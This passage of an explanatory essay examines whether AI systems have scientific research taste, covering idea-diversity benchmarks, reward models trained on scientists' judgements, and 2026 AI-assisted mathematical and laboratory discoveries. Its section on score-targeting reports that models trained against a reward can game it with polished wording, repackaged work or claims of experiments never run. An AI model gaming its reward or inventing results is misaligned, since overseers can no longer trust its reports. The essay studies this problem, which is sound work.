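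The last column adds up to 1.92 bits. The maximum for seven categories is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits, so the normalised entropy is 1.92 ÷ 2.81 = 0.68. The human ideas scored 0.93, and the nine models scored between 0.55 and 0.76. The human ideas were as varied as if they were spread evenly over about 6.1 motives, and DeepSeek's as if spread evenly over 3.8. Entropy measures only variety, so a program that picked its motives at random would score 1 even if its ideas were bad.

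Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were good but formed a narrow set. The model that labelled the ideas rated Claude's as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, but nearly half of Claude's were about connecting separate lines of research. The same tendency appeared when Chen, Zhao and Cohan reduced each idea to a sentence. "Integrate" was the main operation in 34% of the ideas from two of the models and in 2% of the human ideas. "Replace", as in swapping out a component that keeps failing, was the main operation in 9% of the human ideas and less than 1% of the models'.

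Extra reasoning strengthened the habit in both models tested, raising the share of ideas about making connections from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the survey of preprint authors, however, the reasoning models had covered a wider range than the others. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts didn't weaken the habit either. The field mattered more. In machine learning, 59% to 82% of the models' ideas were about making connections, compared with 14% of the human ideas. In the natural sciences, the figures were 24% to 54% for the models and 10% for people.

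### Published papers as a standard

Researchers drop many ideas before writing a paper, and reviewers at selective conferences and journals reject many more. If scientists often think of combining two methods but then find that the combination doesn't work or that reviewers think it's dull, such ideas will be rare in print. Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared published papers, which had already passed this selection, with the first idea each model produced. IdeaTaste is less selective because it includes preprints, but it still leaves out every project that failed before anyone wrote it up.

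The human ideas were also reconstructed from finished papers, by a language model. A paper's account of its motivation can be tidier than what happened. Karikó and Weissman's 2005 paper, for example, could present a question that had taken them years to reach as an obvious gap. The model was told to look for each paper's innovation and its departure from earlier work, which would favour specific, original-sounding descriptions. Almost none of the 11,683 human ideas came out as a superficial combination of earlier work, which is hard to believe of so many papers and suggests that the extraction improved the ideas.

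The models saw only six abstracts, so they had little to work with except the relationships between them. Researchers also know about failed experiments, the quirks of their equipment and what colleagues said at a conference. The original instructions also asked the models to "synthesize" the research gap across the papers. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan tried more neutral wording, the share of ideas about making connections fell from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The word itself was therefore not the cause, but both versions still told the models to base their ideas only on the papers supplied. A fairer test would add raw data or a puzzling result to the six abstracts and see whether the models still tended to propose connections.

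The comparison is also an unfair test of whether a model has a narrower range of ideas than a person, because the human ideas came from thousands of teams and each set of AI ideas came from one model. A single scientist asked for 11,683 ideas would probably repeat a few favourite approaches too. The comparison is much more relevant to what would happen if thousands of teams took their ideas from one model. Using several models might not add much variety, since all nine leaned the same way. Given the same earlier papers, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also produced ideas that resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea.

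A research community can be wrong about what is worth studying. In the early 1990s, a model that proposed modifying mRNA would have matched almost nothing scientists were working on. Zhong and colleagues accept that their scores measure agreement with a community's choices, not scientific merit. A low score is still concerning if the proposals are also less likely to work, but a model that matched the community's choices perfectly would add little to what researchers were already going to do.

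### Matching later papers that did well

One way to bring in merit is to give more credit for matching papers that succeeded. *HindSight*, by Bo Jiang, does this for 200 ideas from Llama-3.3-70B on ten topics in AI. Half came from a version that started from an existing paper and retrieved related work from before June 2023. The other half came from the same model with only the name of the topic. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea's score depends on its best match:

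score = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if a top conference accepted the paper

An idea with no match scores 0. Ideas from the version that read earlier papers averaged 0.297, and 81% of them matched a later paper, compared with 0.119 and 42% for the version that didn't. A model judge gave the two sets nearly equal scores, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. It tended to score ambitious but vague proposals highly. For example, it gave an 8 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning several AI agents, which matched no later paper.

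This suggests that reading the literature helps a model anticipate research, although the version that did better also started from a paper someone had selected, which supplied part of the direction. Extra context did little in IdeaTaste, but all the agents there could already search the literature, so the two results don't conflict.

The scores measure impact less than the formula suggests. The median idea from the better version scored 0.403, nearly all of it from the 0.4 for a conference paper and almost none from citations. "Matching" is also a loose term here, because Jiang used software that measures similarity of wording and topic, and at a slightly lower threshold almost every idea matched something. The advantage of reading earlier papers ranged from 1.1 times to 3.8 times, depending on the threshold.

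The model's training data may also have included some of the research it was supposed to predict, because the data ran to December 2023, six months into the prediction period. One of Jiang's best examples is an idea for controlling image generators that matched IP-Adapter, a method with 1,397 citations. IP-Adapter appeared in August 2023, so the training data could have included it.

No researchers wrote ideas for the same test, so *HindSight* can't show whether people anticipate later work better than models do. It also compares each idea with at most 30 months of later work.

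### The range of topics in 41.3 million papers

The 2026 *Nature* study by Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked at what scientists published when they used AI, whereas nobody has to act on the ideas in these tests. It analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

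Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, but the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used software that represents each paper as a point, with similar papers close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. After 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. A single unusual paper can determine the result in a sample, but the AI papers were also more concentrated by a measure based on entropy, and they covered a smaller range in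 more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The 4.63% figure is the difference in topic range between papers that used AI and papers that didn't, although Hao and colleagues describe it as AI adoption shrinking the range, which sounds like a change over time. Because the AI papers were less than 1% of the total, science as a whole may not have narrowed. Papers that use any particular technique might also cover fewer topics than the rest. Physics papers that use telescopes, for example, are probably less varied than those that don't. Comparing AI with other techniques would show whether its effect is unusual.

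The most likely explanation is that scientists use AI where there is plenty of data to analyse. AI use was related to the availability of data, but hardly at all to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. A dermatologist with thousands of labelled photographs of skin has an obvious use for AI, while someone studying a rare event may have no use for it. If rewards for using AI draw more scientists to subjects rich in data, questions without much data could get less attention. Hao and colleagues worry about this, but say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

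Most of the AI in the study could not have chosen a topic. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are older techniques for sorting and simplifying data. They also included convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in images. A scientist has to choose a question and collect data before any of these is useful. Large language models were also among the most common methods, but the analysis of the years since 2023 is preliminary. A scientist who asked a chatbot for a research question and didn't mention it would have counted as not using AI.

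Other evidence suggests that AI can widen the range of topics when it removes a shortage of data. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins that had no known structure, basic research on these proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Early drug development had not seen a similar rise. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied papers from three large preprint collections and found that scientists who used language models drew on more varied earlier work. The AI did not have to choose the research question in either study. In the AlphaFold case, biologists decided which proteins to study.

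## Training models on scientists' past choices

Scientists leave a large record of what they value when they rate proposals, accept papers and cite one another's work. If AI systems choose questions badly because ordinary training rarely shows them which questions scientists prefer, then fine-tuning them on these records (further training on a narrower set of examples) should help. Several groups tried this in 2026, and their models got much better at predicting what scientists approve of, but it is less clear whether that counts as research taste.

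### Learning from pairs

The standard method starts with pairs of ideas where somebody preferred one to the other. A reward model gives each idea a score, and a logistic function turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If idea A scores a and idea B scores b,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

If A and B have equal scores, the model gives A a 50% probability of being chosen. The probability rises to 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and 88% if it is 2 points higher. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. When A is ahead by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over thousands of pairs. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A reward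 model of this kind can therefore rank ideas, but it doesn't show whether the best of them is worth pursuing.

Bao and colleagues applied this method to preprint authors' ratings of AI hypotheses, and required the higher-rated hypothesis to lead by a larger score when the two ratings were further apart. They used only four of the ten possible pairs from each scientist's five hypotheses. When they added pairs whose order followed from the others, the model got about 90% of training pairs right but less than 60% of new pairs, a sign that it was memorising.

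On new pairs of hypotheses, the version trained on biology agreed with the scientist 69% of the time about which was more novel, 62% about which was more feasible and 67% about which was more likely to be true. Leading reward models that had not seen the ratings scored around 50%. As a human baseline, Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that a second set of reviewers put two papers in the same order as the first set 61% of the time.

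The 69% and the 61% come from different tasks. In the conference task, different reviewers often scored the two papers being compared, so a harsh reviewer and a generous one could reverse their order. Bao and colleagues therefore treat the conference figure as a minimum that a reliable model should beat. The reward model had to predict one person's choices, and it also saw that person's own hypothesis. Since authors gave lower novelty marks to hypotheses like their own, a program that measured only resemblance might have predicted the novelty choices fairly well.

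The gain over ordinary models also depends on how those models are asked to judge hypotheses. When OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research scored each hypothesis in a pair separately, it agreed with the scientists on novelty only 43% of the time, partly because it often gave both the same score, and ties counted as mistakes. When asked directly which was better, it reached 61%, though models asked this way changed their answers depending on the order and wording of the question. Training on scientists' ratings still seems to have helped, but by about eight points rather than 26.

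### Learning from journal decisions

Ratings are expensive to collect, but journals have been sorting papers for decades. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used that record in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. In the original study, released in March 2026, they had a model reduce each of 120 management papers published after June 2025 to a short pitch containing only the research question and the theory behind it. The task was to tell from the pitch which of four levels of journal had published the paper. Each level had 30 pitches, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

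The researchers tested eleven leading models, giving them written criteria for a good idea. They also fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with the level of its journal. The human expert panel had 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and a second panel had 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

| Who judged the pitches | Correct level |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading models, on average | 31.1% |
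| The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

The majority votes leave out pitches on which the panel tied. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, but more ratings probably wouldn't have changed much, since the junior panel gave about 21 per pitch and did no better.

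The untrained models mostly failed by rating pitches too generously or too cautiously. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single level, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest one. This suggests that they misjudged the cutoffs between journal levels, which is a smaller defect than being unable to tell a better idea from a worse one. A second test, which asked models to pick the better of two pitches from different levels, supports that reading. GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 84% after it, and GPT-5.2 was right 79% of the time with no special training. These scores are far above any model's on TASTE, perhaps because papers from different levels of journal differ more than proposals that have already passed several filters.

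Similarly, the experts agreed moderately about which pitches were better but hardly at all about which level each belonged to. They didn't take the pairwise test, so it is unclear how much of the fine-tuned models' lead would remain on that test.

Gong and colleagues later extended the work to eight social sciences, fine-tuning three small models in each for about $80 in fees and 72 hours of processor time. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, while GPT-5.5 averaged 30.9% across the eight fields. People took the test only in management.

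A score of 85.5% seems too high for a judgement on which experts disagree so much. Because the labels come from the journals, a model could succeed by learning which topics and phrases are typical of each journal. Gong and colleagues reply that if such cues were enough, models without fine-tuning would not score near chance. But a model can't match cues to labels until fine-tuning teaches it which go together. A test on journals left out of the training data would help to settle the question.

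Two of their other experiments give mixed evidence. When they cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had learned something beyond the wording. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The models trained on management averaged 32% to 38% on the other seven fields, while models trained on the field being tested averaged 58% to 65%. So most of what the management models learned was specific to management, or at least to its journals.

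### From judging papers to proposing ideas

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead, and went on to train a model that proposes ideas. They built 720,341 pairs of preprints from the same subfield and about the same date, in which one preprint had clearly more citations than the other. A model called Scientific Judge read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and picked the preprint it expected to have more citations. It was trained with a verifiable reward, which was 1 if its pick matched the citation record and 0 if it didn't.

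The table gives results for the version based on Qwen3-30B, an open model. An answer counted as correct only if it was right in both orders of presentation.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same years as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training data ended | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
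| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The gain on papers from 2025 held for those published after the base model's release, so memory of the papers can't explain it. The biology result is weaker because it amounts to nine more correct answers out of 160. Some of the smallest models appeared to improve greatly, in one case from 5% to 62%, but much of that improvement came from no longer choosing papers based on the order in which they appeared.

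GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test with no such training. In each pair on that test, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, so the result suggests that general models can already predict citations fairly well when the gap is large. Models did badly on TastyBench, which included only fairly successful papers. Choosing among such papers is closer to the choice a scientist faces.

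Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes a follow-up to a highly cited paper, given its title and abstract. The model generated eight ideas for each paper, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. Training made the model more likely to produce ideas like those the judge preferred.

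GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, not people, judged the results by voting on which of two ideas would get more citations, the same comparison the judge made during training. They chose the trained 30B model's ideas over its untrained version's 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from later in 2025. The trained model's ideas beat the three voting models' own ideas 54% of the time on average, up from 30% before training, but still lost to Gemini 3 Pro's.

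The team also trained a version of the idea generator with a judge that had never learned from citations. Its ideas beat the untrained model's 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement came from training against a model judge, with or without citation data. Learning from citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 on the later papers. The experiment shows that training can make proposals win more often when other models judge them, but leaves open whether scientists would want to work on them. Bao and colleagues found that model judges agree only weakly with scientists, and nobody has carried out these ideas.

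### One researcher's preferences

Journals and citations reflect the average judgement of thousands of people, but a scientist choosing a project may care more about what suits them. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five "researchers": three AI models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) and two people who had doctorates or were working towards them. Each researcher rated 2,000 AI-generated ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests. Each reward model learned from its researcher's ratings of all five ideas for a request at once, using an extension of the logistic rule from two options to several.

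The next table shows how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as the human researcher, on requests that were not in its training data.

| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Agreement with researcher 1 | Agreement with researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
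| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

For each researcher, the reward model trained on their own ratings did best, but only by two points for one and five for the other. Most of what the reward models learned was common to both researchers, and the AI models shared much less of it. The comparison with the AI models isn't quite fair, because the reward models trained on the AI models' ratings were also given a literature review, and the two trained on the researchers' ratings were not.

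The preferences the two people shared may not reflect taste in questions. The five ideas for each request came from five different models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol. If both people usually preferred the strongest model's ideas, a reward model could have scored well by recognising that model's style. Comparing ideas from the same model would remove that shortcut.

Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B to propose ideas. The two people compared its ideas with those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, without knowing which was which. One preferred the tailored model's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce a combined score of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time. Neither person compared a model tailored to them with one tailored to somebody else. The AI judges did, and they preferred the model tailored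 to them in all six match-ups, so tailoring works at least for a model's preferences.

### When the score becomes the target

Predicting which existing idea people will prefer is safer than training a model to raise the predicted score, because the model can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Gu and colleagues expected that a model might earn a high score for polished descriptions, repackaged old work or claimed results from experiments that never took place. They therefore had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring it, and a third take off points for invented claims, lack of novelty and other faults. GPT-5.6 Terra preferred the full system to one without these deductions in 69 of 76 comparisons, so a score learned from 2,000 ratings evidently wasn't enough by itself to keep the ideas good.

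Li and Jacobson (2026) encountered the problem in *MIRAI* even though they didn't train the idea generator. Their program, also called MIRAI, predicts a paper's citations from its title, abstract and date. For papers from 2021, its ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with actual five-year citations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 32 ideas, each combining an older influential paper with a recent one, and MIRAI picked the idea with the highest predicted impact. In a second version, used for comparison, Claude picked the idea instead.

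Unsurprisingly, MIRAI scored its own picks higher than Claude's in 96% of 300 comparisons. GPT-5.4, an outside judge, preferred MIRAI's picks in only 22%, preferred Claude's in 62% and rated the rest as ties. It rated MIRAI's picks as more significant and somewhat clearer than ideas that nobody had selected, but no more novel or technically sound. Li and Jacobson had limited the choice to 32 ideas because a larger pool would make the winner more likely to be an idea that the predictor had overrated.

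GPT-5.4 may simply share Claude's preferences, as Li and Jacobson acknowledge, and nobody yet knows which ideas would have earned more citations. But the disagreement is a reason for caution about any system judged only by the score it was trained to raise. Scientific Thinker's results are more convincing in this respect because three outside models did the judging, although they answered the same question about citations.

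### Whether approval amounts to taste

Citations also reflect fame and fashion, which is partly why Gong and colleagues prefer journal decisions. Journal decisions don't avoid the problem entirely, because they checked the journal rankings in seven of their eight fields against citation figures and the lists universities use for promotions.

Fame can't be the whole explanation for what Scientific Judge learned. Tong and colleagues also tested it on pairs of papers linked to the same computer science professor, from the same subfield and the same three months, and on pairs about very similar topics. The two Qwen3 models still improved by 8 to 12 points. This also counts against the explanation that they learned to pick hot topics, though they may have learned which methods or phrasing were fashionable within a topic. Since abstracts report results, part of the skill is recognising successful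 results, which doesn't help someone decide what to study.

Delayed recognition is a more serious difficulty. The papers from 2025 had at most about 18 months to collect citations before the test, so the test rewarded early attention. A model trained on journal decisions would have learned to give the 1956 study of chickens without a bursa the label that went with *Poultry Science*, and a model trained on early citations might have learned something similar. More data of the same kind would not correct such mistakes, because each one appears in the data as a right answer.

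The same applies to questions that break with a field, many of which never reach these records. Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work. They found that a model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the newer pitches, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. The version trained on older papers also put about 50% too many pitches in the top level. They conclude that the standard has risen while the underlying signal has lasted. The lower score could also reflect the smaller size of the older training set or a change in which topics journals want.

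They recommend using such models to fast-track or reject the clearest cases and leaving the rest to reviewers. The models were 95% accurate on the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest. But this is accuracy in predicting where a paper ended up, and a model could confidently predict that journals would reject an unfamiliar question. If editors followed its advice, its rejections would also enter the next version's training data.

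The best reply to these objections is that scientists also learn their taste from the approval of supervisors and reviewers, which can be as unfair and as dependent on fashion as citation counts. If learning from approval ruled out taste, hardly any scientist would have it. Tong and colleagues cite David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

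That seems right as an answer to anyone who thinks machines can't be taught taste. The experiments are good evidence that part of the gap between models and scientists comes from what the models were trained on. But scientists also develop judgement by running experiments, seeing which of their hunches fail and sometimes trusting a puzzling result over their colleagues' opinion, as Karikó did for years. Bao and colleagues make the related point that a model can learn a community's current taste, but that capturing how the community revises it is much harder.

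A historical test could show whether a trained model has learned more than how to predict editors' approval. Researchers could train it on journal decisions up to 1990, then give it papers that appeared in minor journals soon afterwards and see whether it picks out the few that later changed their fields. A model that had only learned to imitate editors would do no better than they did. The test would be difficult to run because the model's general training data would also have to end in 1990, whereas current models have been trained on text that reveals how those papers turned out.

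## Who chose the question when AI systems did real research

AI systems now produce results that specialists care about, and it is usually possible to find out who decided what the systems would work on. That decision has several parts. Someone sets a goal, someone turns it into a research question, someone picks a method, and someone judges the result. Karikó had her goal years before she had her question. People could give an AI system a goal like hers and leave it to find the question.

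### Four famous problems in mathematics

Between May and December 2026, AI systems settled or helped to settle four famous open problems. People had posed all of them.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs. Each point well inside that grid also has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight points when the two steps are swapped or reversed. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances, which gives about 8n pairs. Larger grids allow better choices than 65, but the gain grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

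OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. The model replaced the grid with more complicated number systems with richer symmetries. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these systems well, but hardly anyone expected them to matter for this problem.

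OpenAI's staff supplied the question while testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, two colleagues checked the proof, and the paper has no human authors. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof too.

The model may still have chosen whether to try to prove or disprove Erdős's conjecture. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which one the prompt asked for. If the prompt left that open, the model went against most mathematicians, who believed Erdős and so saw little point in looking for a counterexample. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts weren't entirely happy with the answer. They thought a proof would have been much richer, because such proofs usually need new ideas that apply elsewhere. But Ars Technica's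 *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) includes a comment from Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse, meaning another polynomial map that undoes it. In two dimensions, the determinant measures how much the map stretches areas near each point. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and subtracting y² undoes it. On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens took the headline of its article, *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026),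 from his post.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work that led to the map. So even the suggestion to look at this problem came from a person. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), that the map is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. Finding it took some judgement about where to search, which is different from choosing the question.

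The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, implies that the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number. Up to a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. Alpöge, who had been interested in the problem since he was a student, announced a proof on 20 November, again with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

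He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), and all the steps were valid. But there is no version people can read. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*). By Heidari and Mohseni's test, the result does well on human direction but badly on human understanding.

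In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A match is smooth if neither the correspondence nor its inverse has sudden corners or infinite slopes. Six papers describe "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. Lean has checked the proof for one of them, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

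Humans posed the question and developed part of the approach. A mathematician can show that two spaces differ by finding different values for an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for both if they match. The lead paper uses an invariant that Kim Morrison had developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that the proof followed this programme. The version that Lean checked uses a different invariant.

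The papers also go beyond the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) lists results on infinitely many exotic spheres and on the exact value of a geometric quantity called the Yamabe invariant. If the model pursued these without being asked, it chose some follow-up questions itself. They are natural questions, since most mathematicians who found one example would ask how many there are, but much ordinary problem selection is of this kind.

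Solving a famous problem is poor evidence of strategic taste. By the time a problem is famous, generations of mathematicians have worked on it, found that it resists the obvious methods and connected it to other things they care about. Anyone who takes it up can rely on their judgment that it is worth solving. The 2026 results show that AI can solve problems of the highest quality once people have identified them, but they don't show whether the models could have identified such problems themselves.

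### When a machine points mathematicians to a question

Mathematicians have sometimes taken a question from a machine, though the best-known cases are older. Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced conjectures that people later proved, but people had chosen the invariants it used. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, used a neural network to study knots. Mathematicians describe knots in two separate ways, one algebraic and one geometric, and the team suspected a connection. They trained the network to predict an algebraic number, the signature, from a list of geometric measurements. It succeeded, and the team analysed which measurements it relied on and identified three. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby then conjectured a relationship between these and the signature, found that their first version was false, and proved a corrected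 one.

People chose the two fields to compare and stated the conjecture, while the network narrowed the search. The network's clue was much like the one Karikó got from transfer RNA.

The new AI results have also raised questions, and people are deciding which to pursue. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, in comments that OpenAI published with the unit distance proof, expects algebraic number theorists to look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry. He judges an AI proof by whether it teaches people something new about the problem, and his answer for this one was a moderate yes. After the Poincaré result, Morrison set up a plan for checking the lead paper's argument in Lean and invited people to use their AIs on it.

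In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Tao said that mathematicians have a sense of smell for when an approach is going wrong, and that it was unclear how AI would get one. Results since then give some reason to think that models have acquired part of this sense, because a model that couldn't tell a promising approach from a hopeless one would be unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample. These results don't show whether models can judge problems in the same way, and nobody has publicly asked them to.

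### Robin, from the name of a disease to a drug

Laboratory science is more informative, because researchers often start with a goal but no precise question. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. The team wanted a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Robin's instruction was little more than the name of the disease. Its agents wrote general questions about the disease, searched the literature for answers and proposed several mechanisms that a drug might act on, each with a way to test it on cells in a dish. A model judged the proposals in pairs, and the winning one involved a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows debris shed by the light-sensing cells. This layer seems to work less well in people with the disease, so Robin proposed looking for a drug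 that would make its cells swallow more debris.

Robin then proposed candidate drugs and ranked them the same way. FutureHouse's scientists tested a selection in the laboratory, and another of Robin's agents analysed the measurements. Y-27632, a compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased the uptake of debris. Robin suggested finding out which genes the compound had switched on. The scientists ran that experiment, and the analysis pointed to a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin also used the first results to suggest more drugs. One that worked well in the dish was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

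The confirmed result is therefore an effect on cultured cells. It makes a trial in patients worth considering, but it doesn't show that ripasudil would preserve their sight.

People chose the disease and built Robin to look for a drug that could be tested in a dish, which ruled out questions about diet or prevention, for example. Within those limits, Robin turned an interest in the disease into a question that a study could answer, the step that took Karikó years. Robin's task was easier, since researchers had already linked the disease to poor clearing of debris and Robin could find that in the literature. Still, it picked one mechanism from several without a person telling it which, so humans only partly posed the question.

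### Other systems in the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist starts with more human input. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any preferences and restrictions (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*). Agents then generate hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and rework the winners. The scientist can step in at any point. In one test, the goal was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts reviewed the ranked suggestions and chose which to test, and some of those drugs inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory.

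José Penadés left even less to the system by asking a very specific question about how certain pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria can turn up in so many different species. The system's top hypothesis, like his team's, was that these pieces of DNA pick up tails from different viruses. Penadés later told *New Scientist* that the parts of the answer had already been published and that the system had put them together.

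Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a broad objective, such as finding out what changes in a tissue as it ages. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that a run lasts up to 12 hours, during which agents read about 1,500 papers and write about 42,000 lines of code. The agents share a running record of what they have learned, which the system uses to choose the next round of analyses. Kosmos therefore makes most of the choices after the first instruction. AutoDiscovery starts without even a broad objective.

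Scientists who checked a sample of statements from Kosmos's reports judged 79% to be accurate. Statements based on data analysis were right about 86% of the time and statements about the literature 82%, but statements that combined findings into an interpretation were right only 58% of the time. When Edison released Kosmos, it also acknowledged that the system often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and recommended running it several times on the same objective. A scientist then has to pick out the run that pursued something worthwhile. Kosmos has plenty of technical skill, but it often misjudges which results are worth pursuing once people stop giving it directions.

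Anthropic has described the most independent case so far. Its biology group, formed in spring 2026, uses Claude to search DNA datasets for uncharacterised protein families. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found one in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system consists of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, whose genes sit beside an array of repeated sequences. Nobody yet knows what these enzymes do. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd set of repeats in bacterial DNA. About 950 agents took part in the search, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), and human scientists did all the laboratory work.

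Noticing which anomalies deserve study is part of strategic taste, so this comes closer to the disputed ability than any of the mathematical results. But people had already decided to look for uncharacterised proteins, and anyone who knows the history of CRISPR would want to investigate an enzyme gene next to a row of repeats. The agents may have needed broad knowledge and patience more than an unusual sense of what matters. A list of the other oddities they found, with who rejected each one and why, would help show whether the agents did the selecting and brought the scientists one candidate, or brought them 200 and left the selecting to them.

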